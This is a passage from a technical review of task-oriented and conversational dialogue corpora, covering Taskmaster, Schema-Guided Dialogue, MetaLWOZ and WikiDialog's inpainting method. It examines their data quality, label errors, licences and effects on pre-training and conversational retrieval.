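*Talking to myself* (Fainberg, Krause and colleagues, 2018) made the most direct comparison between self-dialogues and conversations between two crowd workers. The team had collected 24,283 self-dialogues about films, music, sport and fashion to train the University of Edinburgh's entry for an Amazon chatbot competition. They then collected 618 conversations between paired workers on similar topics.

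The median worker took 14.9 minutes for a paired conversation, compared with 6.5 minutes for a self-dialogue, and much of the paired time was spent waiting for replies. Both workers finished only about a third of the 618 paired conversations. Another 32% were incomplete, and in the remaining 35% one worker left and the other had to imagine the rest, which made these conversations partly self-dialogues.

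Fainberg and colleagues also judged the self-dialogues to be better conversations. In most of the two-person chats, either one worker had to clarify a lot or one had little interest in the topic. They based this judgement on reading the dialogues, not on blind ratings. The workers were also paid strangers with no task to finish, so they had less to talk about than a wizard who has to book a ticket.

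Self-dialogues leave out the kind of misunderstanding that arises in one of the two-person chats, where two American football fans argue about whose team has won more titles. One says that the Packers have 13 championships, and the other replies that they have played 13 times but won only four. The first explains that the other titles date from before the Super Bowl existed, and the second looks it up and concedes. Fainberg and colleagues present this under the heading "Corrections". In one of their self-dialogues, a speaker names *Beauty and the Beast* as a favourite, the other asks "The new one?" and the answer is "No, the cartoon." The clarification goes smoothly because the writer knew the answer before writing the question. A model trained only on such exchanges can learn to ask for clarification but gets few examples of speakers recovering from a misunderstanding.

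Self-dialogues also contain some nonsense. Byrne and colleagues paid raters to judge samples of 1,000 replies from Taskmaster-3. The raters found that 88.4% to 92.4% of the human-written replies that did not depend on a lookup made sense in context. So roughly one in ten of the replies a model would learn to imitate seemed wrong to a reader, perhaps because it repeated a question or got a detail wrong.

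### Answers with nothing behind them

The bot in MetaLWOZ had no timetable or database to consult. Kim and colleagues note that workers invented all the entities in the dialogues, such as the address of a bus stop. In an example on Microsoft's project page, a user asks whether a stop is in operation and the bot answers that it has moved two blocks north. If this reply is a training target, the model is trained to produce "two blocks north" after a context that gives no hint of it. This can teach the model to answer such questions with a confident, specific location without knowing where the stop is.

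The Moon dialogues also contain invented law. Two workers playing the bot explained why the user couldn't own property there, one citing "the Moon Act of 1990" and the other saying that the United Nations had banned development of the Moon in 1995. The treaty that stops countries from claiming the Moon dates from 1967. The workers knew what answer their instructions called for and made up a source to support it, and a model trained on their turns learns to make up sources too.

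A true fact that is missing from the context is no better for training than an invented one, so the real showtimes in Taskmaster-1's self-dialogues don't make them safer. In the *Shazam!* dialogue, the assistant lists the showings of another film as 3:45, 7:10 and 10:10. The worker had seen the cinema's website, but its contents are not in the model's context. As with a URL, the model learns only what such an answer looks like.

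Taskmaster-3 deals with this by putting the lookup into the text. Suppose a user asks for a good action film. The training data gives the next steps as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and has to write a call to a film search, with the genre set to "action".
2. The data supplies the result, *John Wick* and *Jack Ryan*, as input.
3. The model reads the result along with the conversation and has to write the reply, "I found John Wick and Jack Ryan."

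The model is trained to write the assistant's turns and the calls, with the user's turns and the results of the calls used only as input. The names it needs for a reply are therefore already in its input, and it learns to copy them.

Byrne and colleagues took a model trained on web text and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of these ticket dialogues. Raters found that 91.8% of its replies based on a lookup made sense, compared with 93.2% of the human-written replies. The figure was 63.1% for a model trained only on the ticket dialogues. The raters judged single replies on whether they fitted the conversation, and could mark incorrect details as a fault, but they did not try to buy a ticket.

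These benefits depend on keeping the calls. Reducing Taskmaster-3 to a plain list of turns discards their results and recreates the problem. The same is true of Schema-Guided Dialogue, whose facts come from a database and appear in its labels as well as its text. KPT partly remedies this for plain text. Zhu and colleagues take keywords from the dialogue and give them to the model as if they were outside knowledge. The input can then include an invented bus stop that the model has to mention, which trains the model to use the information it receives.

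### How the program's plan shows through

Paraphrasing a badly planned dialogue changes its wording but doesn't fix the plan. In the salon dialogue, the user turns down the first suggestion, asks for the second salon's phone number and address, receives both, and then says, "Actually find me something else", without giving a reason. Probably the program generated a request for details followed by a rejection, and the worker had to make the two sound natural together.

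Another sample dialogue moves from a film to a restaurant to a taxi. The user asks the system to "look around SFO for movie showings", using an airport's code for a city, probably one of the variants that the program substitutes. Later the user asks for a table "for me" at half past five, and the system asks for confirmation of a table for two, although nobody has mentioned a second person. The number is probably the default value of an optional slot. The user agrees, and the system then books a taxi with two seats. Since the dialogue doesn't treat this as an error, a model trained on it learns that assistants may fill in such details themselves.

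According to *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of programs that keep track of what a user has asked for, Wizard of Oz dialogues are natural and varied but people make mistakes when they label them, while simulated dialogues are often limited in complexity and in variety of language.

Rastogi and colleagues know this objection and answer that simulation is the better way to build a corpus of this type, because rewriting a readable sentence is easy and needs no training, the labels come with the outline, and designers can make sure that rare situations occur. They used the flow of conversations in earlier Wizard of Oz corpora to guide their simulator. They did not compare their dialogues side by side with those in other corpora, because no other corpus covered so many of the same domains.

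Vocabulary counts are not enough to compare the two methods. The training set of Schema-Guided Dialogue has 30,352 distinct tokens, compared with 23,689 in MultiWOZ, a corpus of tourist enquiries collected with the Wizard of Oz method. But Schema-Guided Dialogue contains about 3.2 million tokens and MultiWOZ about 1.5 million, and many of the extra words must be names, since its database supplied over 14,000 slot values, compared with 4,510 in MultiWOZ. A fair test would have raters compare dialogues about the same task from both methods without knowing which method produced each one.

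One advantage of the simulator over improvising workers is that it can keep track of details across a long dialogue. In the film and restaurant dialogue, the user settles on *Citizen Kane*, spends several turns choosing a restaurant and then asks when "the movie you found me earlier" is showing. The designers can have the program plan such a reference whenever they want one, and it can also carry a restaurant's address into a later request for a taxi.

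### Identical histories, different replies

*Where is the context?* tests how much the earlier part of a task-oriented dialogue affects what the system does next. In the main experiment, the researchers reduced each MultiWOZ dialogue to a sequence of events, such as "user specifies hotel area" and "system recommends", and built a program that memorises up to ten past events together with the system's next move. On its own training data, the program got an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program makes wrong predictions or misses right ones.) It would have scored 1.0 if the same history always led to the same move.

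Part of the shortfall came from missing information. The score rose to 0.87 when the researchers added whether the database had found no match, one match or several. Most of the rest came from wizards choosing freely between sensible replies. A wizard with several restaurants to offer may recommend one, list them all or ask for more details. Whether the wizard ends by asking if the user needs anything else seems to be random. Removing every conflict left 1,691 of the 8,534 dialogues.

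They repeated a shorter version of the analysis on Taskmaster-1's self-dialogues and found the same ambiguity. Schema-Guided Dialogue has this ambiguity by design, because its simulator chooses moves partly at random.

This is a serious problem for a program that must choose the one correct next move, and *Where is the context?* concludes that neither MultiWOZ nor Taskmaster-1 is suitable for training such a program. It does much less harm to a language model, which learns probabilities over replies. Any dialogue corpus has the same one-to-many problem.

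*Where is the context?* also reports a finding that matters more for pre-training. The researchers cut the history available to their models from ten events to two, leaving only the user's last turn and the system's turn before it. On MultiWOZ the test F1 score fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.45 for another. It stayed at 0.21 for a model that read the full text of the turns and picked a stored reply. Results on Taskmaster-1's self-dialogues were almost the same. If the last exchange is nearly enough to predict the next move, a corpus of 20-turn dialogues gives a model little practice in using the other 18 turns.

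The models scored poorly in this test, which weakens the evidence a little, since a better model might find more use for the early turns. The researchers reply that one of their models is known to use much longer histories on other data. They blame the collection method, because crowd workers who only pretend to want a hotel have no interest in the answers and try to finish quickly. They propose describing a situation to users and letting them explore, and having the computer repeat its earlier response whenever the same situation recurs. *STAR* (2020), a later corpus, gave its wizards a flow chart to follow, which also makes the system's behaviour more consistent.

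The criticism also applies to Schema-Guided Dialogue, despite its planned references. *What Did You Say?* (2022) found MultiWOZ, Schema-Guided Dialogue and SMCalFlow all lacking in turns that depend on the wider conversation or on outside knowledge that the speakers leave unsaid.

### Errors in the labels, licences and current use

Labels matter mainly for training programs that track a user's request. People who label dialogues by hand make many mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues cite a finding of errors in 40% of MultiWOZ's turns, and its maintainers corrected many of them by hand in MultiWOZ 2.1. The labels in Schema-Guided Dialogue come from the simulator, so such errors should be rare. The string search confirms that the worker's sentence contains the right name or time, but not that the worker kept the meaning of the rest.

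Taskmaster's labels are simpler than MultiWOZ's. In Taskmaster-1, annotators mark only the details needed to carry out a transaction, such as the number of guests, and whether the transaction succeeded. Raters judged 93.6% to 97.7% of the API call labels in Taskmaster-3 correct. In one test, API calls generated by a model trained on 10,000 dialogues were correct more often than the human labels for the same contexts (97.1% against 94.6%). Annotators' mistakes probably vary from case to case, so the model learned the usual pattern rather than the mistakes.

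SGD-X, the published extension of Schema-Guided Dialogue, rewords the schemas but does not correct the dialogues. Researchers can use it to check whether a model still works when the wording of a service's description changes.

Unlike DailyDialog's licence, those of Taskmaster and Schema-Guided Dialogue allow commercial use. Hugging Face's *taskmaster1*, *taskmaster2* and *taskmaster3* pages list CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit. Schema-Guided Dialogue has CC BY-SA 4.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset*. Like DailyDialog's licence, it also requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms. The model that wrote WikiDialog's user turns was trained partly on Taskmaster.

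The best evidence that these artificial conversations are useful comes from Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit that converts many dialogue corpora to one format. They pre-trained several models on Schema-Guided Dialogue and all three Taskmasters together, fine-tuned them on MultiWOZ, and compared them with the same models without this pre-training. One model handled the whole task, from reading the user's turn to writing the reply. Its combined score, which covers both completing the user's task and matching the reference wording, changed as follows:

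| Share of MultiWOZ used for fine-tuning | Without pre-training on the four corpora | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| 10% | 48.0 | 62.0 |
| 100% | 67.0 | 71.4 |

The gain from pre-training is largest when task-specific data is scarce. For models that handled only one part of the task, it mostly disappeared when they were trained on the full data, and one model that turns the system's actions into text did slightly worse with pre-training (BLEU 32.1 against 33.6). MultiWOZ is also a corpus of crowd workers pretending to book things, so the experiment doesn't measure how much pre-training would help with real customers.

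In 2026 researchers use Schema-Guided Dialogue mostly as a test. *DarwinTOD* (2026), for example, uses it to test a dialogue system built on large language models. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) links the corpus to the protocol that many AI assistants now use to connect to outside tools. In both the corpus and the protocol, a model reads a plain-language description of a service and can then use it without further training.

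The full Schema-Guided Dialogue corpus has 20 domains and 45 services, and its training set has 16 domains and 26 services. *DarwinTOD* mixes the two, giving the corpus 16 domains and 45 services. Published totals range from 16,000 to nearly 23,000 dialogues, depending on which parts the writer counts. A program planned both sides of every conversation, and no user ever talked to an assistant. Even so, Hugging Face describes the dialogues as conversations "between a human and a virtual assistant", and *DarwinTOD* says that they reflect realistic interactions.

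## WikiDialog: Wikipedia passages turned into dialogues by a model

The system turns in WikiDialog are sentences copied from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the user turns between them. Dai and colleagues at Google built it to train systems that answer a series of questions, because the largest hand-made collections for this had only about 10,000 conversations each. Encyclopedia articles suited this purpose because they are plentiful and their writers often try to anticipate what readers will ask. Dai and colleagues compare an article to one side of an overheard phone call, where a listener can often guess what the other person is saying.

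### How the model learns to fill a gap

They call the method dialogue inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of a picture. The model first trains on complete dialogues. For each dialogue (u₁, …, u_T), a program picks one turn at random and hides it, which leaves

d_m(t) = (u₁, …, uₜ₋₁, ⋄, uₜ₊₁, …, u_T)

where ⋄ marks the gap. The model has to write the hidden turn, and the loss is

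L(θ) = − Σ_d Eₜ log p_θ(uₜ | d_m(t))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the sum is over all the dialogues in the training data, and Eₜ is the average over the random choice of turn. Because of this average, a 20-turn dialogue has about as much weight as a two-turn dialogue.

The inpainting model reads the turns before and after the one it has to write, whereas a model in ordinary response training reads only the turns before it. If the program hides the customer's second turn in the bicycle-shop dialogue, "The back one, and I need it by Friday," the model reads the shop's question before it, "Which wheel?", and the shop's promise after it that the bike will be ready on Thursday. The promise makes it much more likely that the hidden turn mentions a deadline.

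Dai and colleagues used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model already trained on general text. They put a speaker number before each turn to indicate whose turn is missing.

### How a passage becomes a dialogue

The trained model then turns a Wikipedia passage into a dialogue as follows:

1. A program splits the passage into sentences and keeps the first six.
2. Each sentence becomes a system turn, with a gap before it for the user's turn.
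3. The program adds an opening system turn: "Hello, I am an automated assistant and can answer questions about", followed by the article's title. Without this, nothing would indicate that the missing speaker asks questions.
4. The model reads the opening, the first gap and the first sentence, and fills the gap. It uses greedy decoding, which means that it always chooses the most probable next token.
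5. The program puts the new question into the dialogue and adds the next gap and the next sentence. The model fills that gap, and the process continues to the end of the passage.

If s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences and û₁, û₂ and so on are the questions already written, the model writes question i from

(opening, û₁, s₁, …, ûᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁, ⋄, sᵢ)

The model fills one gap at a time because it was trained that way. When it generates a question, its input therefore includes the answer but none of the later sentences. Unlike in a real conversation, the answer is already fixed, and the model has to write a question that fits it.

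Dai and colleagues estimate that generating one version of the corpus with T5-XXL would cost $4,560 at Google Cloud's rate for machines it can reclaim at any time. That is about 2,500 dialogues per dollar, whereas each spoken Taskmaster dialogue cost at least a dollar in pay.

### Three versions and their sizes

There are three versions of WikiDialog. They use the same passages, but the model that wrote the questions learned from different dialogues each time.

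| Version | Dialogues the question-writing model learned from |
|---|---|
| PT | PublicDialog and part of Taskmaster-1 |
| OQ | OR-QuAC and QReCC |
| PTOQ | all four |

PublicDialog contains two million conversations between two people on public forums. Google collected it for its chatbot LaMDA and filtered it with LaMDA's quality and safety models. Most of the conversations have only two turns, so Dai and colleagues added Taskmaster's longer dialogues about film tickets and restaurants. Neither is a question-answering dataset.

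In OR-QuAC, one person asks questions about a Wikipedia article and another answers them. QReCC reuses many of these questions and adds others, but its annotators searched a collection of documents for their own answers. Together, the two sets have about 19,000 dialogues. The OQ version of WikiDialog did not use Taskmaster.

The source text is 11.4 million passages from 5.9 million English Wikipedia articles, and each passage became one dialogue. Dai and colleagues did not filter the passages, but the six-sentence limit truncated about 64% of them. The dialogues contain 56.1 million questions, or about 4.9 each, so an average dialogue has about ten turns.

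OQ, the version that TensorFlow distributes, has 11,264,129 training dialogues and 113,822 validation dialogues. Each record includes the original passage, the article's title and a number identifying each turn's author. Researchers can therefore separate the Wikipedia sentences from the machine-written questions, as Zhu and colleagues had to do for KPT.

Dai and colleagues also made WebDialog by running the PT model on 8.4 million web passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search data. WebDialog has 26.9 million questions, or about three per dialogue.

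### One passage in three versions

The appendix to Dai and colleagues' paper shows what each model wrote for a five-sentence passage about the European School in Munich. The first column below summarises the sentences, which are the same in all three dialogues. The other columns give the question before each sentence.

| Wikipedia sentence | PT | OQ | PTOQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one of thirteen European Schools, three of them in Germany. | What is the European School, Munich? | What is the European School in Munich? | What is the purpose of the European School, Munich? |
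| It dates from 1977 and moved to the Neuperlach district in 1981. | What did the European School, Munich do? | Where is it located? | Where is it located? |
| It mainly serves the children of European Patent Office staff. | Are there any other interesting aspects about this article? | Who attended/teaches there? | Is it open to anyone? |
| However, others can enrol. | Did it serve any other students? | Was it later expanded to serve the needs of the general public? | Are there any other interesting aspects about this article? |
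| Its leaving qualification is the European Baccalaureate. | What other services did it offer? | what types of classes are taught there? | What are some of the courses taught? |

Most of the questions are plausible, and several depend on context. For example, "it" in "Where is it located?" is unclear without the first exchange. But many of the answers fit badly. The first answer doesn't give the school's purpose, which is the subject of PTOQ's question. The second gives the location but starts with an irrelevant founding date. The last names a qualification, but the questions in two of the versions are about classes or courses.

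The third and fourth rows show what happens when the model has access to only one sentence ahead. PTOQ's question is "Is it open to anyone?" The next sentence covers who the school is mainly for, and the fact that others can enrol too comes in the sentence after it. Together, the two sentences would answer the question well, but the model had to put another question between them, and it generated one about whether there were any other interesting aspects. OQ's question there suggests that the school opened to the public later, which isn't in the passage.

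The mismatch can be worse when a passage makes an argument. In a passage about the American Civil War general George McClellan, OQ generated the question "What was his biggest success?" before a sentence about historians who fault him for excessive caution.

The question about other interesting aspects comes from the training data. In *Synthesizing Conversations from Unlabeled Documents using Automatic Response Segmentation*, Wu, Reddy and colleagues (2024) found this type of question in about 4% of QReCC's question-answer pairs and 22.9% of its dialogues. People used it there to move on to a new subject, but a six-sentence passage rarely has a new subject to move on to. Greedy decoding probably makes the question more frequent, because a question that fits almost any sentence is often the most probable one.

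### What human raters found

Dai and colleagues had three raters judge the WikiDialog dialogues from 200 randomly chosen passages, along with the OR-QuAC dialogues about the same passages, in which people wrote both sides. For each question, the raters judged whether it sought information, how relevant it was to the conversation, how specific it was and how well the next turn answered it. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.89 on each point, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

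| Share of questions | PT | OQ | PTOQ | OR-QuAC (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks information | 94.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Follows up on the conversation | 53.9% | 50.5% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| Very specific | 79% | 59.3% | 71.7% | 82.6% |
| Perfectly answered | 31.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% | 39.8% |
| Sufficiently answered | 52.4% | 46.8% | 50.2% | 36.6% |
| Incompletely answered | 15.6% | 19.7% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
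| Not answered at all | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that WikiDialog's answers are as adequate as those in hand-made collections. This is true if the ratings "perfectly" and "sufficiently" count together. The three versions then score 84.3%, 80.2% and 74.6%, compared with 76.4% for OR-QuAC, with no statistically significant difference. But all three have fewer perfect answers than OR-QuAC, and the shortfall is significant for PT and PTOQ. OR-QuAC is also a fairly low standard, because nearly a quarter of its questions didn't get a full answer.

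WikiDialog's questions depend on the earlier conversation somewhat more often than OR-QuAC's do. Dai and colleagues think this is because a Wikipedia paragraph usually stays on one subject. The difference is statistically significant only for follow-up questions in the PTOQ version of WikiDialog.

OQ's questions are the least specific, which makes sense because its model learned from the two sets that contain the "interesting aspects" question. But in the appendix's sample dialogues, that question appears in PT's dialogues about the Munich school and the term "FAQ" and never in OQ's, even though PT's model trained on neither set. Dai and colleagues don't explain this, and they may have swapped the PT and OQ labels in the appendix.

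Wu, Reddy and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the first 50 passages of the public corpus, using the same written instructions. At least three crowd workers judged each question, and GPT-4 then did the same task.

| Share of WikiDialog's questions | 2022 raters (OQ) | 2024 crowd workers | 2024 GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very specific | 59.3% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Perfectly answered | 33.4% | 43.2% | 28.6% |
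| Incompletely answered or not at all | 19.8% | 16.4% | 49.8% |

The human groups agree that between a sixth and a fifth of the questions lack an adequate answer, while GPT-4's ratings put the share at half. Wu, Reddy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gives more extreme ratings than people do, which may explain part of the gap. Fifty passages is also a small sample. On either estimate, a model trained on the system turns as responses will often learn to answer a slightly different question from the one it was asked.

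### What the corpus did for search

Dai and colleagues made WikiDialog to train conversational retrievers, which read a dialogue up to the user's latest question and search a large collection for passages that answer it. An ordinary search engine handles a question like "Where is it located?" poorly because it doesn't have the earlier turns that show what "it" refers to.

To make a training example, a program cuts a dialogue after one of its questions. Everything up to that point is the query, and the passage to find consists of the sentences that haven't appeared yet. If the program cuts OQ's Munich dialogue after "Who attended/teaches there?", the retriever has to match the first three questions and two answers with the last three sentences. Leaving the earlier sentences in the passage would let it succeed by looking for identical text. (The paper's formula starts one sentence later than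 its description, which would remove the answer itself.)

The retriever converts the query q and each passage p into lists of 768 numbers, and their score s(q, p) is higher the more similar the two lists are. The loss is

L = −log ( exp(s(q, p*) / τ) / Σ_p exp(s(q, p) / τ) )

where p* is the right passage and the sum runs over p* and the wrong passages. As in TOD-BERT, the wrong passages in pre-training come from the other examples in the batch, which holds 2,048. The constant τ is 0.01, so small differences in score have a large effect. The retriever writes no text, so the machine-written questions are only input here and never training targets.

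The measure of success is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

MRR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

where N is the number of test questions and rankᵢ is the position of the first correct passage in the results for question i. If the correct passages for three questions come first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.583, or 58.3 when multiplied by 100. MRR@5 gives a question zero if no correct passage is in the top five.

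Dai and colleagues started with T5-Large, a smaller model in the same family as the one that wrote the questions. They fine-tuned one copy directly on each test's training data, and pre-trained other copies on their generated dialogues before fine-tuning them the same way. The CAsT tests are too small for fine-tuning, so they ran those with a retriever fine-tuned on QReCC.

| Test | No dialogue pre-training | Pre-trained on WikiDialog | Pre-trained on WikiDialog and WebDialog |
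|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC (MRR) | 55.7 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| OR-QuAC (MRR@5) | 56.9 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| CAsT-19 (MRR) | 61.0 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| CAsT-20 (MRR) | 34.3 | 43.7 | 51.3 |

WikiDialog helped on every test, but it accounts for only part of the paper's reported gain of up to 40% over earlier systems. On QReCC, the best earlier system scored 41.8. T5-Large scored 13.9 points higher without any generated dialogues, and WikiDialog added another 4.7 points.

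The gain on OR-QuAC may be larger partly because WikiDialog uses the passages from OR-QuAC's own search collection, so the retriever had already trained on the opening sentences of the passages it had to search. QReCC's collection instead consists of 54 million web passages. Adding a second model that reorders the top 100 results reduced the benefit on QReCC, where pre-training both models on WikiDialog raised the score from 68.9 to 70.7.

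With the smaller T5-Base, Dai and colleagues compared several types of pre-training data:

| Pre-training data | QReCC (MRR) | OR-QuAC (MRR@5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| MS MARCO, search questions | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| PublicDialog and Taskmaster | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| PAQ, 65 million generated single questions | 57.0 | 62.7 |
| WikiDialog, PT | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| WikiDialog, OQ | 58.9 | 65.3 |
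| WikiDialog, PTOQ | 59.0 | 64.1 |

WikiDialog did best, and turning passages into dialogues clearly helped, since PT's version beat the dialogues its model had learned from. But the three versions performed very similarly. Raters found 79% of PT's questions very specific and only 59.3% of OQ's, yet OQ scored slightly higher on both tests. Questions from the smallest T5 model, which would cost about $240 to generate, were also good enough to beat the earlier systems on QReCC. The search results therefore depend little on the quality of individual questions, and they don't show whether a chatbot should learn to write such questions itself.

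Dai and colleagues also tested how well a retriever works without training on real questions. They pre-trained T5-Base on the PT version and ran it on QReCC without fine-tuning, where it reached nearly 95% of the MRR of the same model fine-tuned on all of QReCC's training data. When fine-tuned on a tenth of that data, it did better than a model fine-tuned on all of it but not pre-trained on WikiDialog.

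In another test on QReCC, they varied the number of dialogues from 10,000 to 11 million. Each tenfold increase raised the score by roughly the same amount, and the score was still rising at 11 million.

### Reuse and successors

Other researchers soon adopted the method and the corpus. *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* (2023) uses the same loss and gap-by-gap procedure to turn documents into dialogues. *Dialogizer* (2023) generates new versions of WikiDialog with a modified model and compares them with the standard method's output as training data for search.

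Wu, Reddy and colleagues report that WikiDialog is also part of the Flan Collection, a large mixture of tasks for training models to follow instructions. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes reversing some of the dialogue tasks, so that a model reads the current turn and has to write the earlier conversation. In a reversed WikiDialog example, that conversation would include machine-written questions.

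Wu, Reddy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in the Munich dialogue where two sentences belong in one answer. Their method, SynCARS, lets the model either write a question between two sentences or leave the space empty, which joins them into one system turn of up to three sentences. They removed every training question containing "other interesting" and added Dolly, a question-answering set with longer answers. Their dialogues average about 3.5 questions instead of 4.9.

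GPT-4 rated 43.0% of the questions in SynCARS as perfectly answered, against 28.6% for WikiDialog. The difference was much smaller when crowd workers rated them, at 45.7% against 43.2%. Wu, Reddy and colleagues report this smaller difference as highly significant (p = 0.00047), but a gap of 2.5 points between samples of about 180 and 250 questions could easily be chance. They also compared 1% samples of the two corpora on search. The average MRR@5 on OR-QuAC was 60.9 for SynCARS and 60.1 for WikiDialog, and repeated runs varied by almost as much as that difference.

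*DocTalk* (Lee, Bonab and colleagues, 2025) builds much longer conversations, each from up to three linked Wikipedia articles. Whole paragraphs serve as system turns, and a trained scoring model chooses an order that moves between the articles. A language model then writes a question for each paragraph. The 730,707 conversations average 82 questions each. Five annotators compared 50 of them with 50 from WikiDialog and gave DocTalk's questions 0.96 for specificity and WikiDialog's 0.64. Both scored 0.79 for naturalness.

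Lee and colleagues also continued pre-training Mistral-7B, an open language model, on mixtures in which DocTalk, WikiDialog or plain Wikipedia made up a quarter of the text. This is closer to using WikiDialog for a chatbot than the search experiments are.

| Quarter of the training mixture | CoQA, questions about a passage (F1) | MMLU, general knowledge | ARC, school science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wikipedia | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
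| WikiDialog | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| DocTalk | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

WikiDialog made the model slightly better at answering a series of questions and slightly worse on general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that the large number of machine-written turns caused the loss. DocTalk lowered the general-knowledge score too, so the dialogue format may be part of the cause. The team had to repeat WikiDialog three times to match the amount of text in the other mixtures, which may also have affected the scores.

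In some newer methods, a model writes both sides of the dialogue. *Building Open-Retrieval Conversational Question Answering Systems by Generating Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a language model to break documents into single facts and then write a whole dialogue from 30 facts at a time. A further prompt makes the questions depend more on the conversation, for example by using pronouns. The model's answers can fit the questions, which Wikipedia sentences often don't, but they lack the human authorship of Wikipedia sentences and the chance for other people to correct them.

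Conversational search has largely moved to bigger models that learn from smaller sets of questions. *ChatRetriever* (2024) fine-tunes a large language model for search and compares it with older systems, including Dai and colleagues' retriever. In *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues trained GritLM, a language model that can also search, on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that often change subject. GritLM's MRR on TopiOCQA rose from 24.3 to 42.2.

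*Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an MRR of 57.2 on QReCC's 8,209 test questions. The model rewrites the user's question, runs a search, reads the top five passages and rewrites the question again, for up to five rounds. It can also write an imagined answer and search for passages that resemble it, the reverse of what the inpainting model does. T5-Large reached 60.4 with WikiDialog in 2022, but Dai and colleagues trained that retriever, whereas Coelho and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search, without training it.

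## Why machine-written user turns are a quality risk

To pre-train KPT, Zhu and colleagues kept WikiDialog's system turns, which are sentences from Wikipedia, and left out the model-generated user turns "to ensure data quality". WikiDialog supplies about 41% of KPT's samples, so the decision affected much of the training. They don't explain what is wrong with machine-written questions, and the evidence on that point is mixed.

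### What the rule did in practice

Using only the system turns could mean that Zhu and colleagues kept the questions in the context and used only the Wikipedia sentences as training targets, or that they deleted the questions, so that each sentence follows the one before it.

The reported total is 4.7 million context-response pairs from 1.0 million WikiDialog dialogues. The average dialogue has about 4.9 questions, each followed by one Wikipedia sentence, and the first turn is never a response.

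| Treatment of WikiDialog | Pairs per average dialogue |
|---|---|
| Every turn is a target | 8.8, or 9.8 with the opening greeting |
| Only system turns are targets, and the questions stay in the context | 4.9 |
| The questions are deleted | 3.9, or 4.9 with the opening greeting |
| KPT's published counts | 4.7 |

KPT therefore didn't learn to write the questions. The counts don't show whether it read them, because two of the treatments give 4.9.

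The description of the method suggests that the model's training input included WikiDialog's machine-written questions. Zhu and colleagues define the context as all the turns before the response, and their algorithm has no exception for WikiDialog. Keywords from the questions could also reach the model, because in half of the training examples the algorithm adds keywords from one to five randomly chosen other turns of the dialogue, some of which would be user turns.

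The code is consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues loaded their data with ConvLab-3, and parts of its development history are public. *extract keywords use gpt2-large and train t5-key2gen* (zqwerty, 2022) contains an early script for building the pre-training data. The zqwerty account appears to belong to Qi Zhu, KPT's first author. For each turn, the script writes out the turn's keywords, every earlier turn by either speaker, and a label for the speaker who comes next, with the turn itself as the target. This version covers only MetaLWOZ, Schema-Guided Dialogue and the Taskmasters, and uses both speakers' turns as targets. A later change by zqwerty, *add key2gen metric. pre-training dataset add dailydialog*, adds DailyDialog but not WikiDialog.

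The program that converts WikiDialog is in a separate set of changes by zhuqi, *Merge pull request #74 from ConvLab/convlab_exp*. It reads the OQ version, keeps both the questions and the Wikipedia sentences, and labels each with its speaker. It opens only one of the 99 training files, about 1% of the corpus, so it can't be exactly the program that produced KPT's million dialogues. Zhu and colleagues' page for the finished toolkit lists 11 corpora, but not WikiDialog or Reddit, and shows no folder for keyword pre-training. The questions probably stayed in the context, but this code lacks the step that would prove it.

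The experiments in the body of the KPT paper don't test the rule either. A proper test would train two more models on the same million dialogues, one that also learns to generate the user turns and one with those turns removed from its input.

The argument for the rule seems to have three premises, which Zhu and colleagues leave unstated:

1. A model learns to produce its training targets, so a model trained to write machine-written user turns would pick up the generator's habits.
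2. Those habits differ from the habits of real users, because the generator wrote each question to fit an answer that already existed.
3. Machine-written user turns do harm even as context, because the model never reads a question that it ought to query or decline.

KPT's rule stops the model from learning to write such questions, but it solves only part of the problem if they also do harm as context.

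### Learning to write the questions

A model learns to imitate its targets because the loss rewards imitation. The risk is greater with WikiDialog because Dai and colleagues generated it with a model that always chose the most probable next word.

Suppose that, before a certain kind of sentence, people would ask "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" 30% of the time and each of five more specific questions 14% of the time. A generator that had learned these proportions perfectly but always chose the most likely question would write the stock question every time. A model trained on its output would then learn that people always ask it.

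Some developers use machine-written questions as targets. *sampled dialog zsopt data*, a set of instruction-training examples on Hugging Face, contains a WikiDialog dialogue about bird flu that ends with the user turn "Was there any other cases?" The target is the next Wikipedia sentence, so the bad grammar appears only in the input. But another example asks the model to write the conversation that led to a given response about a French-language play. If that example also comes from WikiDialog, its target includes the machine-written questions and any mistakes in them.

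It is less clear that these habits would harm a chatbot, which only writes system turns. KPT puts a speaker label before every turn, so a model could learn one style for users and another for the system. But models do mix up the two roles. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports a test in which GPT-4o played a user asking a multiple-choice question. When the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o gave one about 61% of the time, although a real user with that question wouldn't know the answer.

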